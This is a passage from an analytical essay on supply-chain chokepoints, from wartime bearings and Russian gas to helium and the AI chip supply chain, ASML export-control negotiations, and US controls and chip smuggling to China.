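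Another explanation for what happened at Schweinfurt is that the Americans stopped too soon. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that simultaneous and constantly repeated attacks on all the bearing plants would have brought arms production to a standstill after four months. Speer may have exaggerated, but the pause gave Germany time. Bombing did work against synthetic fuel plants, which the Allies attacked repeatedly from May 1944. The Survey found that output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. Germany had few other sources of oil, and its air force could not fly on anything else. So an economy can't always replace what it loses, and Olson's argument means only that planners can't judge whether something is replaceable by how widely it is used.

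### Russian gas in 2022

A similar argument broke out in Germany after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany had bought about 55% of its gas from Russia the year before, and politicians, companies and economists disagreed about what would happen if the supply stopped.

Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, warned that a stop to Russian energy imports could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. Tom Krebs, an economist writing for a research institute close to the trade unions, estimated that it could cost as much as 12% of GDP. But *What if?* (2022), by Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues, estimated a loss of 0.5% to 3%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not really work.

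Much of the disagreement was about substitution. Industry leaders thought about particular factories that would have to shut and the customers who would then be unable to get chemicals or glass. Bachmann and colleagues assumed that each factory could replace very little of its gas, but that the economy as a whole had more options because customers could, for instance, import the products that took the most gas to make.

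Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline from June and stopped them at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (2023), by Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, examines the effects on Germany. German gas use fell by about 20%, with industry cutting 26% and households 17%. Gas from other countries replaced much of the remaining lost supply. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell sharply, but total industrial output fell only a little. The economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023.

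Moll and Schularick had both worked on the low forecast, so they were judging their own side of the debate, but the main facts are not in dispute. Whether those facts vindicate the forecast is less clear. The economists were debating an embargo in April, which would have left less time to fill gas stores than the actual stop in late August did. The winter was also mild, the government set aside up to €200 billion to shield consumers and firms from high prices, and European buyers outbid poorer countries such as Pakistan for shipments of liquefied gas. Energy-intensive production also stayed low afterwards. Still, there was no collapse on the scale Brudermüller feared, and Germany did not abandon Ukraine to get its gas back.

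### Helium in 2026

Analysts can also miss a dependence altogether. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and to find leaks in vacuum chambers. The US Geological Survey (USGS) put helium on its list of critical minerals in 2018 and removed it in 2022. Fortier (2022) explained the method to a Senate committee in *Statement of Dr. Steven M. Fortier*. The USGS gave a mineral a high risk score if production was concentrated in countries that might stop supplying the United States, American users relied on imports, and the mineral was a large expense for important industries with low profits. It also listed any mineral with only one domestic producer.

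Helium failed both tests, largely because the United States is the world's biggest producer. Some people asked the agency to keep helium on the list, but the agency replied in the Federal Register (2022) that the comments arguing for particular minerals had not shown errors in the data or a single point of failure.

The Department of Energy left helium off its own list for another reason. Its *Notice of Final Determination on 2023 DOE Critical Materials List* (2023) explained that the assessment covered only materials that end up in the finished product. Helium cools the chip but is not part of it. The department acknowledged that a helium shortage could affect chip production. Helium was also not among the ten minerals the Interior Department added to the USGS list in 2025, a year after the government sold its helium reserve.

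Other countries were much more exposed. South Korea got 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). An American list could be right about the American supply and still miss a risk to the Asian factories that make most of America's advanced chips.

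Iranian strikes shut down Qatar's helium production around the start of March 2026, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz kept existing supplies from leaving. About 30% of world supply was lost. Later that month, Tom's Hardware reported in *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* that chip factories were weeks away from being affected.

Chipmakers seem to have coped with the helium shortage so far. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix said that it had several sources and enough in stock, and that there was almost no chance of the shortage affecting it. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, has three helium suppliers, and only one was rationing. In November, a chemist interviewed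 for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any factory closing. Companies' statements about their own supplies are not the best evidence, but a wave of closures would have been hard to hide.

The chipmakers did this in a way close to what Olson described, without finding a substitute for helium. A physicist told Marketplace that neon, one of the few other gases that might work, could be 10,000 times as expensive. But chipmaking uses about a fifth of the world's helium, so the two-thirds or so that remained was more than three times what the industry needed. Chipmakers could get enough as long as other users went without.

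Helium spot prices tripled during the Iran war, and a University of Chicago laboratory that uses helium to cool research magnets learned that its supplier would deliver only half of the previous year's amount, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*. The magnets help researchers develop cancer drugs and can break if they lose their helium. Olson wrote that the least important uses give way, but he was thinking of governments at war that could decide what was important. In a market, the users who can't pay are often the ones who go without, even if their work is important.

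So the official lists missed the risk, and the early alarm then exaggerated it. The danger has not passed. Qatar has said it will take at least three years to get the damaged site fully working again. Most American helium comes from one facility in Wyoming. In *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, Wang (2026) warned in July that Asian factories were swapping one dependence for another. In October the Department of Energy finally added helium to its list.

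### Four questions to ask about a candidate

These cases suggest asking some questions before treating something as a chokepoint: who else could supply it, how soon they could do so, what it would cost, and who would pay for the search.

A search for alternative suppliers should include current sellers, firms that used to make the product, firms that make something similar, and users who could give up their own supply. Such users provided most of the helium that kept chip factories running.

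How soon a target can work around a chokepoint matters only in comparison with how long it can wait. Germany's bearing stocks lasted long enough for its engineers to redesign equipment. But a new mine takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, and few firms keep ten years of stock.

Cost is easy to misjudge because people compare a substitute's price with the normal price, when the better comparison is with the loss from going without. A substitute at 20 times the normal price is too expensive for a product made mostly of that input, but acceptable for one that needs only a few cents' worth.

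Analysts most often skip the question of who pays. Several start-ups want to produce helium in the United States, but their biggest difficulty is raising money, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). A consultant in the article expects the shortage to end almost at once if the Strait of Hormuz reopens. Investors presumably know this too, and few of them will want to fund a plant that could lose most of its value right after a ceasefire. Helium's place on the government's list of critical materials could help, because it makes more public funding available.

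Gallium, a metal used in some chips, shows how much this last question can matter. China produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, so it would score high on any concentration index. But the answers to the first three questions are encouraging. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Akimitsu reports that Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Their owners could add recovery equipment without opening a mine. Gallium is also such a small part of a chip's cost that chipmakers could afford many times the current price.

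No company has much reason to be the first new producer of gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all used to produce it and stopped when cheaper Chinese metal arrived, and a new producer would face the same competition as soon as China chose to sell more. The buyers would all benefit from a second source, but each would rather someone else paid for it. A government could solve this by promising to buy a certain amount at a fixed price for some years. Without such a promise, China's hold on gallium may last a long time, even though the metal is not hard to find.

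## Who can refuse whom in the making of AI chips

Gallium is only one of the things an AI chip needs. Making the chip involves companies in at least half a dozen countries, and at several steps a single company or government could stop the work by refusing to do its part.

### From design to finished chip

The American company NVIDIA designs about 86% of AI chips, by Akimitsu's figures. Three companies have 74% of the market for the specialised software that chip designers use to lay out circuits. Much of this software comes from the United States, so the US government could cut off a foreign designer. NVIDIA can also refuse customers, who may find it hard to switch because a different chip can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The richest customers can design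 their own chips. Google does, and mainly because of those chips it held more compute at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, according to the research group Epoch AI.

A factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and the factory washes away the softened parts and etches the material underneath. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and can make chips down to the generation that the industry calls 7 nanometres. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and make chips of the 5-nanometre generation and beyond.

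Nikon also sells DUV immersion machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard, explains why EUV machines are extremely hard to copy. A laser fires at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, so that they give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine steers it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Canon has spent years on a rival method that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but it still lacks a stamp that doesn't wear out.

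Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors, almost all of them at TSMC. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one unit, and TSMC does about 90% of that work too. So Taiwan's government could block the production of AI chips at two steps.

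China could refuse to supply refined minerals, and has already restricted exports of some. Ore is less of an obstacle because, wherever Akimitsu has figures, reserves are spread over more countries than either mining or refining. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but holds about 1% of the reserves. It got this position by building refineries, and other countries could build them too, though it would take years.

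The table shows Akimitsu's HHI scores for concentration as of July 2026.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | top company 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | top three 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | top three 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top company about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium | China 99% | 9,804 |
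| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | about 10,000 |

All of these scores come from one preprint, which compiles them from market research firms, government statistics and other sources of uneven quality. Some are less independent than they look, since the 8,100 for packaging is just TSMC's 90% share squared and a market with one seller scores 10,000 by definition. The score for models uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, so it leaves out everyone who uses a developer's own app directly. Still, companies probably do compete much more in selling AI models than in making the chips those models run on.

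Counting by country changes the memory score, as it did for model developers. If the largest memory maker has a 57% share and the score is 4,174, the other two must have about 21.5% each. SK Hynix is the largest, so the two South Korean makers together have about 78%. Counting them as one supplier raises the score to about 6,600.

Governments can also refuse access in layers with low scores. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that Europeans could not use them for nearly three weeks. Those users could turn to other models, such as the Chinese models that anyone can download, which accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July. An order stopping TSMC's exports would leave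 its customers with far fewer alternatives.

### Why compute looked easier to govern

Policymakers had settled on chips as the place to intervene in AI long before these scores existed. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest argument for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need compute, data and algorithms to build an AI model. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can control compute more easily than the other two because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies produce it. They rated compute high on all four properties, and neither data nor algorithms high on any.

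Large amounts of compute are easier to detect than algorithms because they take up space and use a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 AI chips uses more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. The data centre around it can cover several football fields and needs building permits and a grid connection.

This property has weakened somewhat. Sastry and colleagues already warned that owners might put data centres underground, and that seeing a building does not reveal what runs inside it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that developers may be able to spread one training run over several sites or among many loosely connected participants. They could then keep each part below the size that officials look for, and no single operator could shut the run down. The paper still describes export controls (rules that goods may leave a country, or reach certain buyers, only under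 licence) as useful. That seems right, because splitting up a training run does not reduce the number of chips the developer needs.

Chips are excludable, meaning that their owner can keep others from using them. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at the same time. Algorithms are harder to control because, once published, they can spread at almost no cost. The United States tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s, for example, and failed.

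The owner of a chip can still exclude people as easily as in 2024, but a government that controls exports has a harder job because it gives up physical control when it lets the chip leave. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the government would then have to check who uses the chips, notice when they move on through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent compute or combining many weaker chips. Export controls alone do not enable it to do any of this. The US Commerce Department recently restricted one route, the use of AI chips in foreign data centres, though exemptions remain, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The department now depends on data centre companies to know their customers, much as the Treasury depends on banks.

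Quantifiability has probably weakened the most. Officials can still count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but those numbers have become a worse guide to what a developer can do with the chips. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold for the most capable models at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about a ninth of that in two years, so a model could have it and stay well below the threshold.

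Developers can also get more out of a small model after training by having it produce many answers and picking the best, letting it reason for longer, or connecting it to other software so that it works through a task in steps. These methods also require chips, so they undermine rules based on the size of a training run much more than control over who gets chips.

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, has held up best. There is still one maker of EUV machines and one dominant maker of advanced processors. Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The main exception is China, where local companies' share of chipmaking tool sales rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to *Not all America's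 new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an Economist analysis in Hindustan Times.

### How Washington reached a Dutch machine

A Dutch company, ASML, controls the most concentrated step. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Chinese factories could still buy DUV immersion machines, which can also make advanced chips if enough steps are repeated, though slowly and with a lot of waste. Industry insiders in the same Economist analysis think that about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%. The US government wanted to close this route too, but American law does not normally apply to a machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands and sells to China.

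It had two legal ways around this, the first through the machine's parts. For most destinations, American export rules cover a foreign product if more than a quarter of its value comes from controlled American parts. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* lowered this threshold to zero for certain lithography machines when the buyer would use them to make advanced chips, so a single controlled American part was enough.

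The other was the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a product was made. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, American export law can cover an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major part of that factory, is itself such a product. The item need not contain anything American. Each version of the rule applies only to particular goods, destinations and users.

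In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. It covered machines made with American technology, and also machines containing essential components, such as chips, that nobody could produce without that technology. Lithography machines contain many chips, and chipmakers use American software to design them and American tools to make them. So a Dutch machine can come under American law because of how a factory in a third country made one of its chips.

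ASML can't easily rid itself of its American connections, because EUV has used American technology from the start. After Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel organised a group of companies to continue the work. The group admitted ASML but kept out Nikon and Canon because of trade tensions with Japan. ASML received a licence to use the American research and later bought the leading American lithography company. It now makes its EUV light sources in San Diego and its inspection tools in San Jose. If ASML ignored an American order, Washington could stop shipments from both places.

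### The negotiations over ASML, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States could not simply impose export restrictions, "because the Americans need us too". Dylan tested this claim by interviewing senior former officials from both governments who took part in the negotiations and comparing their answers with the public record. The essay previews a longer paper, and Dylan does not report the number of interviewees.

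The choice of case matters more than the number of interviews. ASML has the strongest position of any company in the chip supply chain, so if a chokepoint can give any medium-sized country leverage, it should give the Netherlands leverage. If it doesn't, countries with weaker chokepoints would have less reason to expect leverage from theirs. Dylan, too, counts a chokepoint as leverage only when it changes or limits a decision.

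The United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and then asked its allies to follow. In January 2023 President Biden raised DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. In June the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's three most advanced DUV models. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, by lowering the threshold for American content to zero.

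The Dutch government had little reason of its own to impose these controls. China bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, and one former US official told Dylan that the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

Still, the Dutch seem to have gained something by cooperating. American officials described the controls of October 2022 as a down payment. They hurt US companies first, Lam Research most, which showed the Dutch that Washington would share the cost. The Netherlands also gained time. Its controls came five months after the deal, and in September 2023 it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the restricted models until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines that October and 16 in November. China's share of its immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

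Dylan doubts that much of this was leverage. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials found out how many machines ASML was shipping, they objected, and the Dutch government revoked licences in January 2024. One former official said the Dutch commitment had somehow been "garbled or misunderstood".

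The delay still seems to have had some value. Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, by one estimate in the Economist analysis, and revoking a licence does not bring back machines already installed there. It is unclear whether the Dutch government bargained for the extra sales or failed to notice them, but Dylan found that it was surprised by how much ASML had sold.

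Officials told Dylan that the foreign direct product rule had been available from the beginning and easy to use, a "pistol on the table". Dylan found in the interviews that they had held back from using it mainly because the Biden administration wanted good relations with its allies. Some had also worried that foreign companies would replace American parts to escape American law, as businesses had warned in public comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security. No former US official mentioned a fear that the Dutch would retaliate.

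This evidence is limited because people who won a negotiation may remember being more confident than they were, and officials may not volunteer worries that turned out to be unfounded. But the finding fits what happened after the United States claimed authority over two Dutch machines in October 2023. The Dutch government did not respond by holding up EUV machines for American customers. Dylan even suggests that the American rule may have suited the Dutch, who could tell China that they had no choice.

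In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licences for ASML's 1970i and 1980i chipmaking machines, copying the relevant American wording. Dutch members of parliament had asked what the American rule meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML had struggled to get licences in both countries, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters. The American rule had an exception that depended on the exporting country, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained, so the Netherlands regained control over these licences by adopting the American restrictions.

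### Withholding machines and withholding consent

The Netherlands could have stopped EUV machines from reaching TSMC and Intel, but that would have been a disaster for the American chip industry and for ASML, and nobody in the negotiations seems to have taken it seriously. For a while, the Dutch government did withhold its consent to restrict sales to China.

If the Dutch refused consent, the United States could restrict the machines itself under the foreign direct product rule. That was legally simple but would have upset an ally and encouraged companies to avoid American parts. The Dutch could therefore expect roughly the concessions Washington would make to avoid those effects. Under an administration that cared a lot about alliances, these were a few months' delay and some sharing of the losses. Economists at the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation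 gives Europe leverage. This is true up to a point, but Europe has less leverage when an American government is more willing to act alone.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would in its original form give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American export controls. If they didn't, the US government would have to claim authority over any chipmaking machine with even one American component or piece of software. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. According to IO+, Chinese factories' output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without maintenance. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15%.

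The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable and, Casteels notes, sent a trade delegation to lobby against it. There is no sign that it threatened to withhold anything. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century.

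### Three conditions, and South Korea

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs three things to have real leverage over a leading one:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing access would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for long enough, both within the same supply chain and in other areas such as finance or defence.

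The Netherlands meets the first condition but not the other two. Less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe, so a Dutch ban on its exports would stop nearly all of the company's business. ASML also needs American light sources, and the Netherlands needs American goodwill in other areas.

These conditions are what it takes to win an all-out confrontation. Small concessions require less, and the Dutch obtained some without meeting the conditions. The conditions also assume that the government can direct the company, but in 2023 the Dutch government and ASML were not fully aligned. One US official recalled that ASML's chief executive blamed the government when the Americans complained. The blogger guywj adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that squeezing a national champion could discourage people from founding the next one in the same country.

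South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and their supplies would be hard to replace for a few years. If those supplies stopped, Micron would have to make more than four times as much as it does now to fill the gap, and new memory factories take years to build. But Micron already knows how to make the product, whereas ASML has no competitor that can make its most advanced machines, so South Korea's leverage would probably end sooner than the Netherlands'.

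The second condition is harder to judge. Without Korean memory, most of the AI chips that American companies have ordered could not leave the packaging plant, and the United States might well lose more in dollars than South Korea. But South Korea's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's and chips are among its biggest exports, so it would almost certainly lose more as a share of its economy. Dylan's condition does not specify whether to compare losses in dollars or as a share of the economy. The share probably matters more to a government deciding how long it can hold out.

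South Korea fails the third condition most clearly. The American rule of December 2024 that extended controls to foreign chipmaking machines also introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, and companies had until the end of that month to comply. Because Korean memory makers use American tools and software, the foreign direct product rule lets Washington apply its controls to their products, as it did to ASML's. The United States also has troops in South Korea to help defend it against the North. A Korean government might use its companies' position to get a later deadline or an exemption for existing customers, but it would take an enormous risk if it tried to stop the memory from reaching NVIDIA.

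## What denying AI chips to China has done

The United States has used its hold over the chip supply chain mainly against China. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these rules, later said they aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Four years on, Chinese companies still train strong models, mostly on American chips, and Americans still disagree about whether the controls worked.

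### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. NVIDIA responded by selling Chinese customers versions of its best chips with slower connections. In November 2022, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the lost business.

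In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion and set a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A limit on computing power alone would let a company sell two small chips in place of one large one. NVIDIA then designed the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the new limits. The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again that summer. In August President Trump said that NVIDIA and its American competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China in return for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

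The Biden administration had also tried to control AI chip exports to the rest of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the chips to almost any country, with quotas for most countries and easier terms for 18 allies. The Trump administration announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

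In December 2025 Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20 but not NVIDIA's best chip. Since January 2026 BIS has considered these sales case by case. The conditions include enough supply for American customers, compliance procedures at the buyer and independent checks, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026). The US government also takes 25% of the sales. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

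Beijing discourages and restricts purchases of American AI chips so that buyers turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, though it made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. An AFP report in Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* described weak demand from Beijing and American conditions that made shipments difficult to approve. In November NVIDIA announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China at all, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). So for most of 2026 both governments were holding up the same sale, Washington to keep the chips from helping Chinese AI developers and Beijing to protect Chinese chipmakers.

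Chinese companies could also rent NVIDIA chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips because data centres there served Chinese customers over the internet, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect that requires a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese parents access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

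The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. This goes beyond controlling what crosses a border, and it may be vulnerable to legal challenge. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and it supported a bill that would have given it authority over those services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now says that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

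### A guard with something to sell

BIS writes the export rules, but NVIDIA and the companies that build servers with its chips decide whom to supply. Their biggest test so far has been Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making it the largest buyer in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows American export rules.

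On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them and will probably not get one. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to a Megaspeed affiliate. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect because the department left out the foreign direct product rule it usually attaches. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate version of that rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

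The listing came during a scandal at NVIDIA. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Jensen Huang denies giving her confidential information, and China calls the spying accusation groundless.

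In May 2025 NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He blamed companies several sales down the chain from NVIDIA and said NVIDIA had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). In a claim that nobody has proved in court, Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in data centres, including a project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen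 Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

NVIDIA has less reason to refuse customers than the banks that enforce American sanctions. A bank that closes an Iranian trading company's account gives up a small fee to protect its access to dollars, so it tends to refuse customers when in doubt. NVIDIA earns the same from a chip wherever it ends up, and a customer that passes chips on can be one of its largest. Refusing that customer means losing a certain sale, while failing to notice a diversion may cost NVIDIA little unless investigators can show that it knew or should have known.

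NVIDIA's limit on rentals seems to reflect this. In November, shortly before the government's rule, it told data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre with 100,000 chips could therefore have rented about 49,000 of them to Chinese customers. Under the government's rule, it needs a licence to rent them more than about 750.

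The government acted more slowly than NVIDIA against Megaspeed. NVIDIA stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after some of its inspections were blocked, and the Commerce Department took another 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed. According to *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026), NVIDIA says the department never sent it the formal letter that tells a supplier to stop shipping to a customer. The government was also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had not listed Megaspeed, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the November rule. The government also has a financial interest in approving H200 sales, because it takes a quarter of the revenue.

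Huang has promised a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software that tracks chips after sale. These may help, but the officer and the committee work for the seller. Congress is considering bills that would give the government more control over the checking.

### How many chips reached China

Researchers measure China's computing power in H100-equivalents, where a chip that does half as many calculations a second as NVIDIA's H100 counts as half of one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power.

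Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Epoch AI says this is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, implying a supply of around 1.2 million from those sources. On that basis, all estimated smuggling, documented or not, increased China's supply by a little over half. The range of estimates is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Another research firm, SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted NVIDIA hardware needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power has reached China, which could mean 1.5 million chips or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

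Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. New York prosecutors allege that defendants diverted servers worth at least $510 million to China over about three weeks in spring 2025. In October 2026 the Justice Department arrested the owner of another company in a case involving $300 million of servers. None of these defendants has been convicted.

NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that researchers and governments had found diversion of less than 0.5% in recent court cases, "a drop in the bucket" (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Court cases cover only the smuggling that was caught. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 276,000 chips to China in 2026, or 4% of what American companies planned to make, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).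 Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the smuggled chips with, since that many would be a small share of NVIDIA's sales but a large addition to China's supply.

*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* reports an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, that the January rule allows legal sales of about 900,000 H200s. An H200 does about as many calculations a second as an H100, so sales on that scale would have raised China's total at the end of 2025 by nearly half, adding more than the middle estimate for all the smuggling up to then.

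The controls have made AI chips scarce in China but have not kept them out. Expansión, citing the Financial Times, reports that black market prices doubled within a few months. None of these figures include chips rented in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs better information about customers to work out how China uses its computing power.

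### What Huawei and SMIC can make

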